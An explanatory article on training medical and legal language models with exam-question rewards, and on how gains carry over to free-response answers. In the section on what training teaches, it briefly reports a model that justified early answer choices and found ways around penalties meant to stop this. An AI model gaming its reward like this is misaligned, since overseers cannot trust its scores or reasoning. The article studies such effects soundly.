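# From exam questions to open-ended practice: how medical and legal AI training carries over

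## Exam questions as training rewards, and what transfer means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, also teaches them a good deal of medicine and law. Developers then train them further for particular jobs. For medical and legal work, much of that further training uses multiple-choice questions from licensing exams for doctors and lawyers.

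People who consult a doctor or a lawyer describe a symptom or hand over a contract, and they need advice or a document back rather than a choice from a list of options. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, that success on exams does not reliably carry over to medical practice. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, treat multiple-choice tests as an early signal that captures factual recall more than usefulness. Both judgements concern the value of exam scores. The effect of exam training on a model is a separate matter and takes some care to measure.

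### One question in three forms

MedQA is the best-known collection of medical exam questions for language models. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, 10,178 of them for training.

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a MedQA item about a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant. She has had burning on urination for a day, despite drinking extra water and taking cranberry extract. Her temperature, pulse and blood pressure are normal, and she has no tenderness over the kidneys. The examinee must choose the best treatment. The table shows this item beside a version without answer options and an invented message from the same patient.

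| Form | What the model receives | What settles the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice item | The case, the question and six options: ampicillin (A), ceftriaxone (B), ciprofloxacin (C), doxycycline (D), nitrofurantoin (E), none of the above (F) | The letter E |
| Free response | The case and the question, with no options | Whether the model's own words mean nitrofurantoin |
| Patient's message | "I'm 22 weeks pregnant and since yesterday it burns when I pee. Cranberry isn't helping. What can I take?" | No key exists; somebody has to judge the whole reply |

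A few lines of code can mark the multiple-choice item, but free response is harder to mark. "Macrobid" is a brand name for nitrofurantoin, so it is correct, but a simple text comparison would reject it. A physician could also defend cephalexin, an antibiotic missing from the list. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a second language model that compares the answer with the key.

The exam item includes examination results that make a kidney infection unlikely, but the patient's message doesn't, so a good reply asks about fever, back pain and allergies and sends her for a urine test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) argues that a correct decision about a drug may depend on whether someone first checked kidney function, allergies and interacting medicines. Tests that ask for replies to messages like hers are open-ended evaluations. Physicians or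 a judge model often mark them with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth positive or negative points.

### How the training loop works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries many answers, and training makes the answers that earn reward more likely. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by comparing the answer with a key. *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a simple form of this procedure in AlphaMed, a medical model. One step of its training runs as follows.

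1. The model receives 64 exam questions and writes eight answers to each. Chance plays a part in how a model picks its words, so the eight differ.
2. A program looks for the final letter, which the prompt tells the model to put in a box at the end of its reasoning.
3. The program compares the letter with the key. A match earns 1, and a wrong letter or a missing box earns 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that the better answers in each group of eight become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

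Liu and colleagues ran 300 such steps. "Better" in step 4 means better than the rest of the group, by this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose three of the eight answers to the pregnancy question end in E. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The algorithm then raises the probability of the words in the correct answers and lowers it for the wrong ones, with a cap on each update to prevent abrupt changes to the model. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question on that pass.

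The reward depends only on the answer letter, not on the argument for it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes such rewards as sparse, meaning that every word before the end earns zero and a single number then scores the whole response. A sound argument and a muddled one get the same reward if both end in E.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put the risk into a formula. The probability that faulty reasoning still lands on the right option is

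(1 − λ) × s + λ ÷ n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the share of the model's choices that are blind guesses, and s is how strongly the model favours the right option for some other bad reason, such as the weakness of the alternatives. Pure guessing earns the reward a quarter of the time with four options and a tenth of the time with ten. Weak options make a guess more likely to succeed. Doctors generally avoid both ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy, so a model that knows only that can rule out two of the six options and guess among the rest.

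Developers differ in how they score formatting. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a point for badly formatted answers. *InfiMed2* (2026) describes a medical model that also reads images, trained with a reward that gives correctness nine times the weight of formatting. Its training too samples eight answers per question, and the training data include MedQA items.

### Why medicine and law adopted exam questions

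Verifiable rewards had their early successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a solution or run the code. Most professional work has no such check, and licensing exams come closest to providing one. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) started from 192,000 medical exam questions, explaining that such questions are plentiful and their answers are typically objective and accurate.

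Legal AI has been trained in the same way. For *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 26,365 multiple-choice questions from an existing legal dataset and added 1,700 from China's National Judicial Examination. The reward depends mainly on whether the chosen answer matches the key, with small additions for formatting and for a judge model's assessment of the legal reasoning.

Developers disagree on how to fix the guessing problem. Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the questions without options and discard any whose answer might not be unique. That left about 40,000 questions, and because one disease or drug can go by several names, GPT-4o also had to check the answers. *LegalOne* (2026), on a family of Chinese legal models, instead generates multiple-choice questions from legal documents and gives each one 16 options, which cuts the chance of a correct blind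 guess to about 6%. Guo and colleagues also prefer to keep the options, because rewriting discards the wrong ones, which exam authors chose to catch common confusions. In their experiments, even two-option questions were useful for training if the wrong option was tempting enough.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the older way to specialise a model, trains it to reproduce worked examples. Unilaw-R1 was trained with both SFT and RL. Its SFT examples each contain a question, a written chain of reasoning and an answer, while its RL examples leave out the reasoning, which the model has to work out itself.

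Good reasoning is expensive to write, so developers usually have a stronger model produce it. Liu and colleagues built AlphaMed partly to avoid that cost, going straight from an ordinary chat model to RL. Many teams still do SFT and then RL. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and its average score on a set of exam-style medical and biology tests rose from 55.4% before their training to 59.8% after SFT and 63.9% after RL.

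Zhang and colleagues compared RL and SFT by training the same small base model on the same MedQA questions with each method. The two scored about the same on MedQA's own test questions, but RL led by about 8 percentage points on the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder test not used in training. Some of that lead may come from reasoning before answering, because the SFT model had learned only to state an answer. Both tests were multiple choice, so the result applies to unfamiliar questions and doesn't show whether RL's lead would hold in unfamiliar formats.

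### The format gap and the transfer ratio

Let M be a model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, and F its accuracy on the same questions with the answer options removed.

format gap = M − F

The format gap describes one model at one moment. The transfer ratio describes a course of training, so it needs scores from before (M₀ and F₀) and after (M₁ and F₁). For a model that trained on multiple-choice items,

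transfer ratio = (F₁ − F₀) ÷ (M₁ − M₀)

Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 65% with options and from 35% to 40% without. The model has improved on both formats, but its format gap has widened from 15 points to 25. The transfer ratio is 5 ÷ 15, or one third, so each point gained with options brought a third of a point without them. The gap widens by the multiple-choice gain times (1 − transfer ratio), here 15 × ⅔ = 10 points. Whenever training raises the multiple-choice score, any ratio below 1 therefore widens the gap, but only a negative ratio means that the model got worse at free response.

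Now put that model, A, beside two more invented ones with the same final scores.

| Model | With options | Without options | Format gap | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 65% | 35% → 40% | 15 → 25 | ⅓ |
| B | 60% → 65% | 35% → 40% | 25 → 25 | 1 |
| C | 50% → 65% | 45% → 40% | 5 → 25 | −⅓ |

If these models are tested only after training, all three show a gap of 25 points. In B, the whole gap existed before training. In C, training reduced the model's ability to answer unaided. Measuring the gap once therefore doesn't show what the training did. Finding the effect of training requires giving the same base model both tests before and after.

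Arithmetic alone would also produce some gap. A model that knows the answers to 35% of four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 51% with options, since a quarter of its guesses succeed. If training raises the share it knows to 40%, its score with options rises to 55%, a gain of less than 4 points. Model A gained 15 points, so the other 11 or so must come from something that helps only when the options are shown.

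Published studies often report only half of what the ratio needs. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaMed scored 15.5 points higher than its base model on MedQA after training on just 1,200 questions, but all six of their tests are exam-style question sets, so the study supplies the ratio's denominator and not its numerator. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested one base model and its trained descendants on questions answered with option letters, short answers and ranked lists. Their figures also show how much the starting point can depend on the prompt. The untrained model averaged 13.4% on multiple-choice questions with a plain prompt and 31.2% with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, so any gain from training looks about 18 points larger when measured from the lower figure.

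The choice of comparison matters for open-ended tests too. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one general-purpose base model, some on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward and others on chat prompts scored by a learned model of human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies to everyday requests, the base model won 4.3% of comparisons. Mathematics training raised that to 29.9%, a large gain for a skill the reward did not target, but chat training raised it to 61.2%. Mathematics training therefore produced a little under half the improvement that chat training did.

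### Three things the training could have taught

A model like A has learned something, but its scores do not show whether that is skill at taking the test, better recall of stored knowledge, reasoning that works in new settings, or a mix of these.

Test-taking skill would include spotting the odd option out, or settling on a letter early and justifying it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues saw their model start justifying early choices partway through training, and it found new ways around their attempts to penalise this. Guo and colleagues found that a model does best when the training and test questions have the same number of options. A model trained on two-option questions scored 52.4% on ten-option ones, against 58.6% for a copy trained on ten. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models score well above chance when they see only the options.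 OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 56% that way on a set of school science questions. Gains from test-taking skill should disappear when questions have no options.

Stored knowledge means facts a model absorbed in pretraining, whether or not it can produce them when asked. The training loop provides an answer key but no text to learn from, and it can reinforce a right answer only if the model sometimes gives one. So a plausible effect of RL is that a model that named nitrofurantoin in three of eight attempts comes to name it in seven. That gain would remain if the answer options were removed, but it would not extend to facts the model never encountered in pretraining.

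Reasoning that works in new settings would transfer further. A model that had learned to weigh findings against one another should do better on unfamiliar exams and in free response, and perhaps also notice that the pregnant woman's message leaves out whether she has a fever. Liu and colleagues found step-by-step analysis in AlphaMed's answers, although no one had given it examples to copy. This suggests that the model learned to reason, but the written steps may not be what produces the answer. McKinney and colleagues cite a study in which cutting the written reasoning short, or adding errors to it, often left the final answer unchanged.

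## The same medical questions with and without answer options

Several research groups have measured the format gap by giving already trained models the same medical questions with and without answer options. Every model they tested did worse without the options. These studies show how large the gap is, but not how much of it exam training caused.

### A fall of 31 points

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers: OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google. For each question, the models first chose a letter from four options, then wrote a short answer to the same question without the options. A judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, was given the text of the correct option, without its letter, and decided whether the short answer meant the same thing.

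Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, or about 31 points, across 2,576 questions from three sets.

| Question set | Questions | With options | Without options | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 1,273 | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 1,000 | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| MedBullets (US exam-preparation cases) | 303 | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |

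OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 23.9 points, and was the best model in the second test and one of the best in the first. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, lost the most, 40.0 points. Some models also changed places in the ranking. Qwen 3.5 9B beat Mistral Large 3 on MedQA with options, 91.9% to 88.8%, but trailed it without them, 55.2% to 65.6%.

The second score depends on how accurate the judge is, so Nananukul and Kejriwal asked an independent expert, a veterinarian, to review 50 of the judge's verdicts. The expert, who saw the key beside each answer, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. The review therefore shows that the judge applied the key properly, but it is weaker evidence about whether other answers would also have been medically sound.

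### Stronger models lose less

With answer options, the larger model of each pair led the smaller by 10.1 points on average. Without them, it led by 13.4 points, and the lead grew in all six pairs. A hospital choosing a small model that it can run on its own computers would therefore underestimate how far that model trails a larger one if it looked only at exam scores.

Whether removing the answer options widens the gap between models depends on how the gap is measured. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.8% with options and 65.9% without, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B scored 77.4% and 49.9%, so Luna's lead grew from about 12 points to 16. But the smaller model made 2.2 times as many errors as Luna with options and only 1.5 times as many without. Scores near 100% leave little room for a lead in points. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that the widening disappears when they measure the gap in odds,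 the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

Other studies also found that better models lose less accuracy when the answer options are removed. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 twice on 191 practice questions for the UK's medical licensing exam. In the first round it scored 88% with options and 68% without. In the later round it scored 94% and 82%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 12. The score without options rose more than twice as much, partly because the score with options had little room to rise.

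The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put questions about the day's news to six chatbots that could search the web. On 850 paired items, accuracy fell from 86.9% with five answer options to about 70–71% without them. The drop was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, and 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

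### Rebuilding a question from its options

A high exam score could also come from memory, since these question sets are public and may have been in a model's pretraining data. To test for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The judge then decided whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. The two best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest on 9.3%.

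A model could produce a match without remembering the question. A doctor who saw only the antibiotics listed in the pregnancy item could guess that it concerns a urinary infection. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another AI model inspect 120 successful reconstructions in two independent passes. Both times, it judged that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook associations, and it found none that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. The absence of such details is weak evidence against memorization, because the prompt had told models to leave out patient details.

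In a second, more convincing check, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete the rest. In one version the prompt named the dataset, which should help a model that has memorised it. The completions overlapped with the real text almost equally in both versions, scoring 22.4 and 22.3 out of 100.

Models answered more accurately on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. With options, they scored 88.4% against 81.0%, and without options, 62.9% against 48.4%. Removing the options therefore lowered accuracy by about 26 points on the questions they could reconstruct and 33 points on the others. If remembered answer letters were raising the exam scores, the drop should have been larger on the questions models could reconstruct, because a remembered letter is useless without the options.

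The advantage most likely arises because easier questions are also easier to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly. Memorised questions also can't account for most of the exam score, because every model answered more than half of all the questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them.

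### What options give away by themselves

Earlier models also scored lower without answer options. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, built FreeMedQA, a set of free-response medical questions with matching multiple-choice versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39 points lower on the free-response versions, and human test-takers scored 22 points lower. Because people also do much better with options, a model's free-response score shouldn't be compared with a physician's multiple-choice exam score. Nananukul and Kejriwal give an expert benchmark of 87% for MedQA, which all six larger models beat with options. Without options the best model reached 76.5%, but the study has no expert score for that format.

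Singh and colleagues then hid more and more of the question text. When the models could see only the options, they still scored 6.7 points above chance on average, and GPT-4o got 37% right. With the question fully hidden, the models' free-response scores were near zero, as expected.

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme result from an exam about an organ that doesn't exist. A physician invented the organ, the "Glianorex", and two language models wrote textbooks and four-option questions about it. Models that had never seen the textbooks averaged 63.8%, while two physicians each scored 27%, about the rate for guessing. DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.5% when shown only the options, and its written reasoning included rules of thumb such as preferring the most specific answer. Because language models wrote the questions, the wording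 may contain clues that other language models pick up more easily than physicians do. The result shows that test-taking skill can raise scores a great deal, but it probably overstates the effect on exams written by people.

### How much guessing explains

Some of the 31-point gap needs no skill at all. If a model knows the answers to 50.9% of the questions, the average score without options, and guesses blindly at the rest, its score with options would be

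50.9 + 49.1 ÷ 4 = 63.2%

Guessing therefore explains about 12 of the 31 points. The models actually averaged 82.3%, which leaves about 19 points to explain.

The same calculation applies to each model. If a model answers F percent of the questions correctly without options, blind guessing among four options on the rest produces a gap of (100 − F) ÷ 4 points. This gap is at most 25 points and is largest for the weakest models.

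A related figure is the share of the questions a model misses without options that it gets right with them. This equals the format gap divided by (100 − F), assuming the model also gets right with options every question it gets right without them. The table applies both calculations to some of the scores from Nananukul and Kejriwal.

| Model | With options | Without options | Format gap | Gap from blind guessing | Missed questions recovered |
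|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 8.5 | 70% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 9.8 | 74% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 10.7 | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 13.4 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 17.5 | 47% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 12.9 | 73% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 15.3 | 65% |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 12.3 | 64% |

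Guessing would account for more than half of the gap between scores with and without answer options for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, but only about a third of it for MedGemma 27B. When given the options, the models correctly answered an average of 64% of the questions they had missed without them. Blind guessing would get 25% of these questions right, and a model that could always rule out two of the four options and guessed between the other two would get 50%.

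### The other 19 points

Part of the remainder is elimination, as with the two unsafe drugs in the pregnancy item. Ruling them out takes medical knowledge, but it helps only when someone has already drawn up a short list. Recognition also depends on having the list. The model may know of nitrofurantoin, fail to name it when asked, and still pick it out from the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal favour these explanations, writing that much of the exam score measures the ability to use the choices.

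Some of the remainder, however, comes from the questions themselves, because many exam items make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, but many statements about that tooth are true. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step for removing such items, whereas Chen and colleagues filtered them out before their free-response training.

Accuracy seems to fall less when questions still make sense without answer options, as diagnosis questions do. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases, revealing the findings over several turns of conversation before asking for a diagnosis. Average accuracy fell from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without them, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 31 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. The two studies differ most on MedMCQA, where the gap was 36 points for Nananukul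 and Kejriwal's general sample and 14 for the diagnosis questions in *ROUNDS*.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used mostly different models and marked the answers differently. Fang and colleagues let their judge see the original options and pick the one that best matched the model's answer, which probably helped the models. Two resident physicians reviewed a sample of the matches the judge had accepted and confirmed only 69% of them, so the true gap may be wider than 20 points. A gap remains even on diagnosis questions. In one set of 99 skin cases, GPT-5 mini diagnosed all of them correctly with options and 85% without.

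Other questions make sense without options but have several good answers. One MedMCQA item asks for a tool used in gene editing, and the answer key lists CRISPR. Zinc-finger nucleases are also used in gene editing but don't match the key. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned exam items into free-response questions only if their wording allowed an answer without the options. Physicians still threw out 167 of 1,200 sampled items as invalid. When a senior physician examined cases where the experts and the judge model disagreed, one recurring cause was that the answer fitted a reasonable reading of the question but not the one the original options implied.

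Strict marking seems to matter less. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections in the sample from Nananukul and Kejriwal. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, which would lower measured accuracy by 5 or 6 points. Models can also lose marks by turning free-response items back into multiple choice, as some reasoning models did on *MediQAl*, a set of French medical exam questions. They made up their own options while reasoning, then replied with a letter that the marker could not interpret.

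A last contributor is that the models processed far fewer tokens, or word fragments, when they had no options. Nananukul and Kejriwal published each model's token totals, counting both prompts and answers, which work out to an average of about 2,200 per question with options and 700 without. The options themselves account for only a small part of that difference. Most of it must be reasoning that the models wrote when they had options and skipped when they didn't, so the 31-point fall partly measures the effect of reasoning less before answering. The published scores can't be used to separate that effect from the effect of removing the options.

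### Whether medical models rely more on the options

MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, the only medical models among the twelve, had the two largest falls. Nananukul and Kejriwal take this as a sign that training on medical data makes a model rely more on answer choices. That would be an important drawback of specialised training, but the evidence for it is weak.

The two MedGemma models come from one family, and MedGemma 27B lost only slightly more than Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model (37.6 points against 36.8). On MedBullets alone, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, and MedGemma 4B lost an average amount. The MedGemma models also don't stand out in the share of questions they missed without options but got right with them. That share was 73% for MedGemma 27B, much like Qwen 3.7 Plus, and 65% for MedGemma 4B, the same as Mistral Large 3. Their scores fell so far mainly because they did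 well on the exam format and missed many questions without options.

They may have missed so many questions because they barely reasoned. MedGemma 27B processed about 1,600 tokens per question with options and 180 without. The questions average 82 words, or roughly 110 of those 180 tokens, which leaves room for little more than an answer. The three models with the largest falls, the two MedGemmas and Qwen 3.5 9B, all cut their tokens per question by a factor of more than eight, while none of the other nine cut theirs by a factor of more than about four and a half.

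Fang and colleagues also tested MedGemma 27B on MedQA cases and got a very different result. Both studies include GPT-OSS 20B, a general model that serves as a comparison.

| Model on MedQA questions | Nananukul and Kejriwal | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% → 56.1% (gap 35.9) | 75.3% → 64.2% (gap 11.1) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% → 62.0% (gap 23.3) | 85.8% → 58.3% (gap 27.5) |

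The general model's gap was about the same in both studies, while the medical model's was three times as large in one as in the other. Fang and colleagues also tested a newer 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, which lost 10.5 points on MedQA without answer options. That fall and the first medical model's were the two smallest among their seven models. Med42, another medical family, lost 18 points in its smaller version and 22 in its larger one, close to the average for the general models. If medical training gave models a fixed reliance on answer options, the gap would not change this much with the test conditions.

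Griot and colleagues offer some support for the opposite view. Two models with further training on medical exam questions scored higher than their base model on the English version of the exam about an invented organ, where medical knowledge could hardly help. They did not score higher on the French version, and the exam had no free-response form.

A proper test of this inference would compare each medical model with its own base model, both with and without answer options. Lasik and colleagues made this comparison on the Polish exams for MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on. The two scored within four points of each other in each format.

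## How training on one answer format changes accuracy on the others

Finished models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of exam training by comparing their scores. Taveekitworachai and colleagues removed most of those differences by training copies of one general model on the same medical questions in three answer formats, then testing every copy on all three. Training on multiple-choice questions raised the model's multiple-choice score by as much as 26 points and its short-answer score by about 3. Most of the multiple-choice gain came from learning to give answers in the form the test required.

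### One base model, three formats

Taveekitworachai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a general chat model with 7 billion parameters. AlphaMed's developers had used the same model and the same 19,778 training questions, which came from MedQA and MedMCQA.

In the first format, the model picks a letter. In the second, it writes one short answer without seeing any options. In the third, it lists several candidate answers from most to least likely, much as a doctor lists possible diagnoses. For the second and third formats, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini reworded each question to make sense without options and dropped those that seemed impossible to reword this way. This left 14,382 questions.

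For supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model wrote worked answers, retrying up to 20 times until a checker accepted one as correct. This produced 16,591 examples for multiple choice but only about 9,500 for each of the other formats, so the supervised copies differ in the amount of training data as well as the answer format.

During reinforcement learning, the model went through the questions twice. It earned half of the reward for starting its reply with its reasoning between a pair of markers. The other half was for correctness, judged by a rule that varied with the answer format. The table applies each rule to an invented reply to the pregnancy question, whose correct answer is nitrofurantoin (sold as Macrobid).

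| Training format | Rule for correctness | Invented reply | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The letter matches the key | E | 1 |
| Short answer | The key's words appear anywhere in the answer | Macrobid | 0 |
| List, any position | The key's words appear in any item | 1. Cephalexin 2. Nitrofurantoin | 1 |
| List, ranked | 1 ÷ position of the first correct item | 1. Cephalexin 2. Nitrofurantoin | ½ |
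| List, ranked by a judge model | As above, but GPT-4.1 mini decides whether an item means the same as the key | 1. Cephalexin 2. Macrobid | ½ |

The final tests came from MedQA, MedMCQA, the health questions in MMLU-Pro and the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4.1 mini also marked the short answers and lists in these tests, with instructions to accept synonyms but reject vague answers and any single answer that named several things.

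### The scores

Taveekitworachai and colleagues published these averages across the four question sets in September 2025. A list counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere on it.

| Model | With options | Short answers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Base model, prompt asking for reasoning first | 31.2% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| SFT on multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
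| SFT on short answers | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| SFT on lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| RL on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| RL on short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| RL on lists, any position | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% |
| RL on lists, ranked | 18.2% | 21.9% | 61.6% |
| RL on lists, ranked by a judge model | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% |
| AlphaMed | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |

Many models in the table score higher on short answers than when given answer options, the reverse of what other studies found. Neither of the two likely reasons implies that options make questions harder.

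The columns contain different questions. The tests with options have 10,691 questions, while the short-answer tests have only the 6,235 that GPT-4.1 mini could convert to that format. MedMCQA lost the most, falling from 6,150 questions to 2,180.

Something is also wrong with the MedMCQA scores for questions with answer options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues also tested, got 94.3% on MedQA but 18.8% on MedMCQA, where guessing among four options would get 25%. Fourteen other models also scored below 25%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, models averaged 76% on a sample of MedMCQA questions, so the low scores probably reflect a faulty answer key or a marking error. Without MedMCQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 72.0% with options and 50.7% on short answers. That gap of about 21 points is much closer to the gaps in other studies. It is therefore safer to compare scores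 down a column than across a row.

### Working out the transfer ratio

The transfer ratio for RL on multiple choice depends on which prompt the untrained model received. With the plain prompt as the starting point,

transfer ratio = (46.3 − 43.2) ÷ (39.3 − 13.4) = 3.1 ÷ 25.9 ≈ 0.12

With the prompt that asks for reasoning first,

transfer ratio = (46.3 − 43.4) ÷ (39.3 − 31.2) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 0.37

The gain on short answers is about 3 points with or without subtracting the effect of the reasoning prompt. The prompt alone accounts for 69% of the apparent gain on questions with options, so subtracting its effect triples the ratio of the short-answer gain to the gain with options.

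The plain-prompt score is a poor measure of the untrained model's medical knowledge. The model scored 18.0% on MedQA, below random guessing, yet it answered 43% of the short-answer questions correctly. It probably could answer many of the MedQA questions but failed to give a letter where the marking program looked for one. Asking it to reason first hardly changed its short-answer score, which should have risen too if reasoning had made the model better at answering medical questions.

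The copy trained with RL on short answers supports this reading. Its training included no answer options, but its score with options rose from 13.4% to 36.8%, which is 90% of the gain from multiple-choice training. Both copies practiced putting a final answer where the program looks for it, and that practice can explain the rise, while skill at comparing options can't.

Two other studies are consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model with RL on medical exam questions, it first gave short, disorganised replies that ignored the required format, then followed the format at great length, and then became concise. Taveekitworachai and colleagues saw reward jump early in most of their runs as the models learned the layout, then climb slowly.

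The lower ratio probably compares the models under the same kind of prompt, because the trained copies seem to have answered the test questions under the plain prompts. After RL on multiple choice, the model's list replies averaged 33 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. The untrained model's averaged 27 tokens under the plain prompt and more than 4,400 under the reasoning prompt. But the higher ratio is more useful to someone deciding whether to train a model, because anyone can change a prompt for free. Both ratios may be too high if the MedMCQA scores are faulty, since errors in the answer key would hide part of the gain on questions with answer options.

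### The same training on other models

Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice training on other starting models. For each format, the table compares each model's score after training with the better of its two scores before training, so that a bad prompt can't inflate the gain. OpenThinker3 is a general reasoning model and m1 is a medical one. Both are based on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Starting model | With options | Change | Short answers | Change |
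|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% → 39.3% | +8.1 | 43.4% → 46.3% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7% → 31.3% | −1.4 | 40.2% → 36.5% | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.8% → 45.2% | +1.4 | 47.2% → 46.1% | −1.2 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 27.6% → 33.7% | +6.2 | 31.0% → 40.9% | +9.8 |
| m1 7B | 39.3% → 45.0% | +5.7 | 39.0% → 41.7% | +2.7 |

On average, the five models gained 4.0 points on questions with options and 2.1 on short answers, a transfer ratio of about a half. Results varied a lot between models. OpenThinker3 gained more on the format it had not been trained on, while Qwen2.5 3B got worse at both. Qwen3 4B's accuracy changed too little for a ratio to be meaningful.

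Some of this variation is probably chance. Two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, apparently trained with the same ranked-list reward, scored 21.9% and 34.6% on short answers. Multiple-choice training gave more consistent results. Five versions of it on the 7B model, with different prompts, rewards and training times, scored between 44.6% and 46.3% on short answers. All five beat the untrained model, so the small gain looks real.

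Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all of the questions are medical. They say the results may not carry over to larger training runs.

### Why AlphaMed did so badly without options

AlphaMed and the copy that had RL on multiple choice started from the same model, trained on the same questions, and scored within about a point of each other when given answer options. On short answers, however, AlphaMed scored 9.5% and the copy 46.3%. AlphaMed's transfer ratio is negative under both prompts, about −1.2 with the plain prompt and −3.0 with the reasoning prompt. Its developers could not have found this with their exam-style tests.

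Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest two causes. AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps, and its reward had no layout component. They tested each by changing their own training.

| RL on multiple choice | With options | Short answers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| No reward for layout | 39.6% | 46.2% | 37.9% |
| Twice as many passes through the questions | 40.0% | 45.1% | 35.5% |
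| Plain prompt during training | 39.8% | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| No prompt during training | 39.0% | 46.1% | 41.9% |
| AlphaMed | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |

Neither training longer nor dropping the layout reward comes close to reproducing AlphaMed's scores. The longer run took roughly 310 steps, about as many as AlphaMed's 300, and lost only a point on short answers. The results rule out either change as the sole cause, at least in this set-up, but not the two together, because no version combined them.

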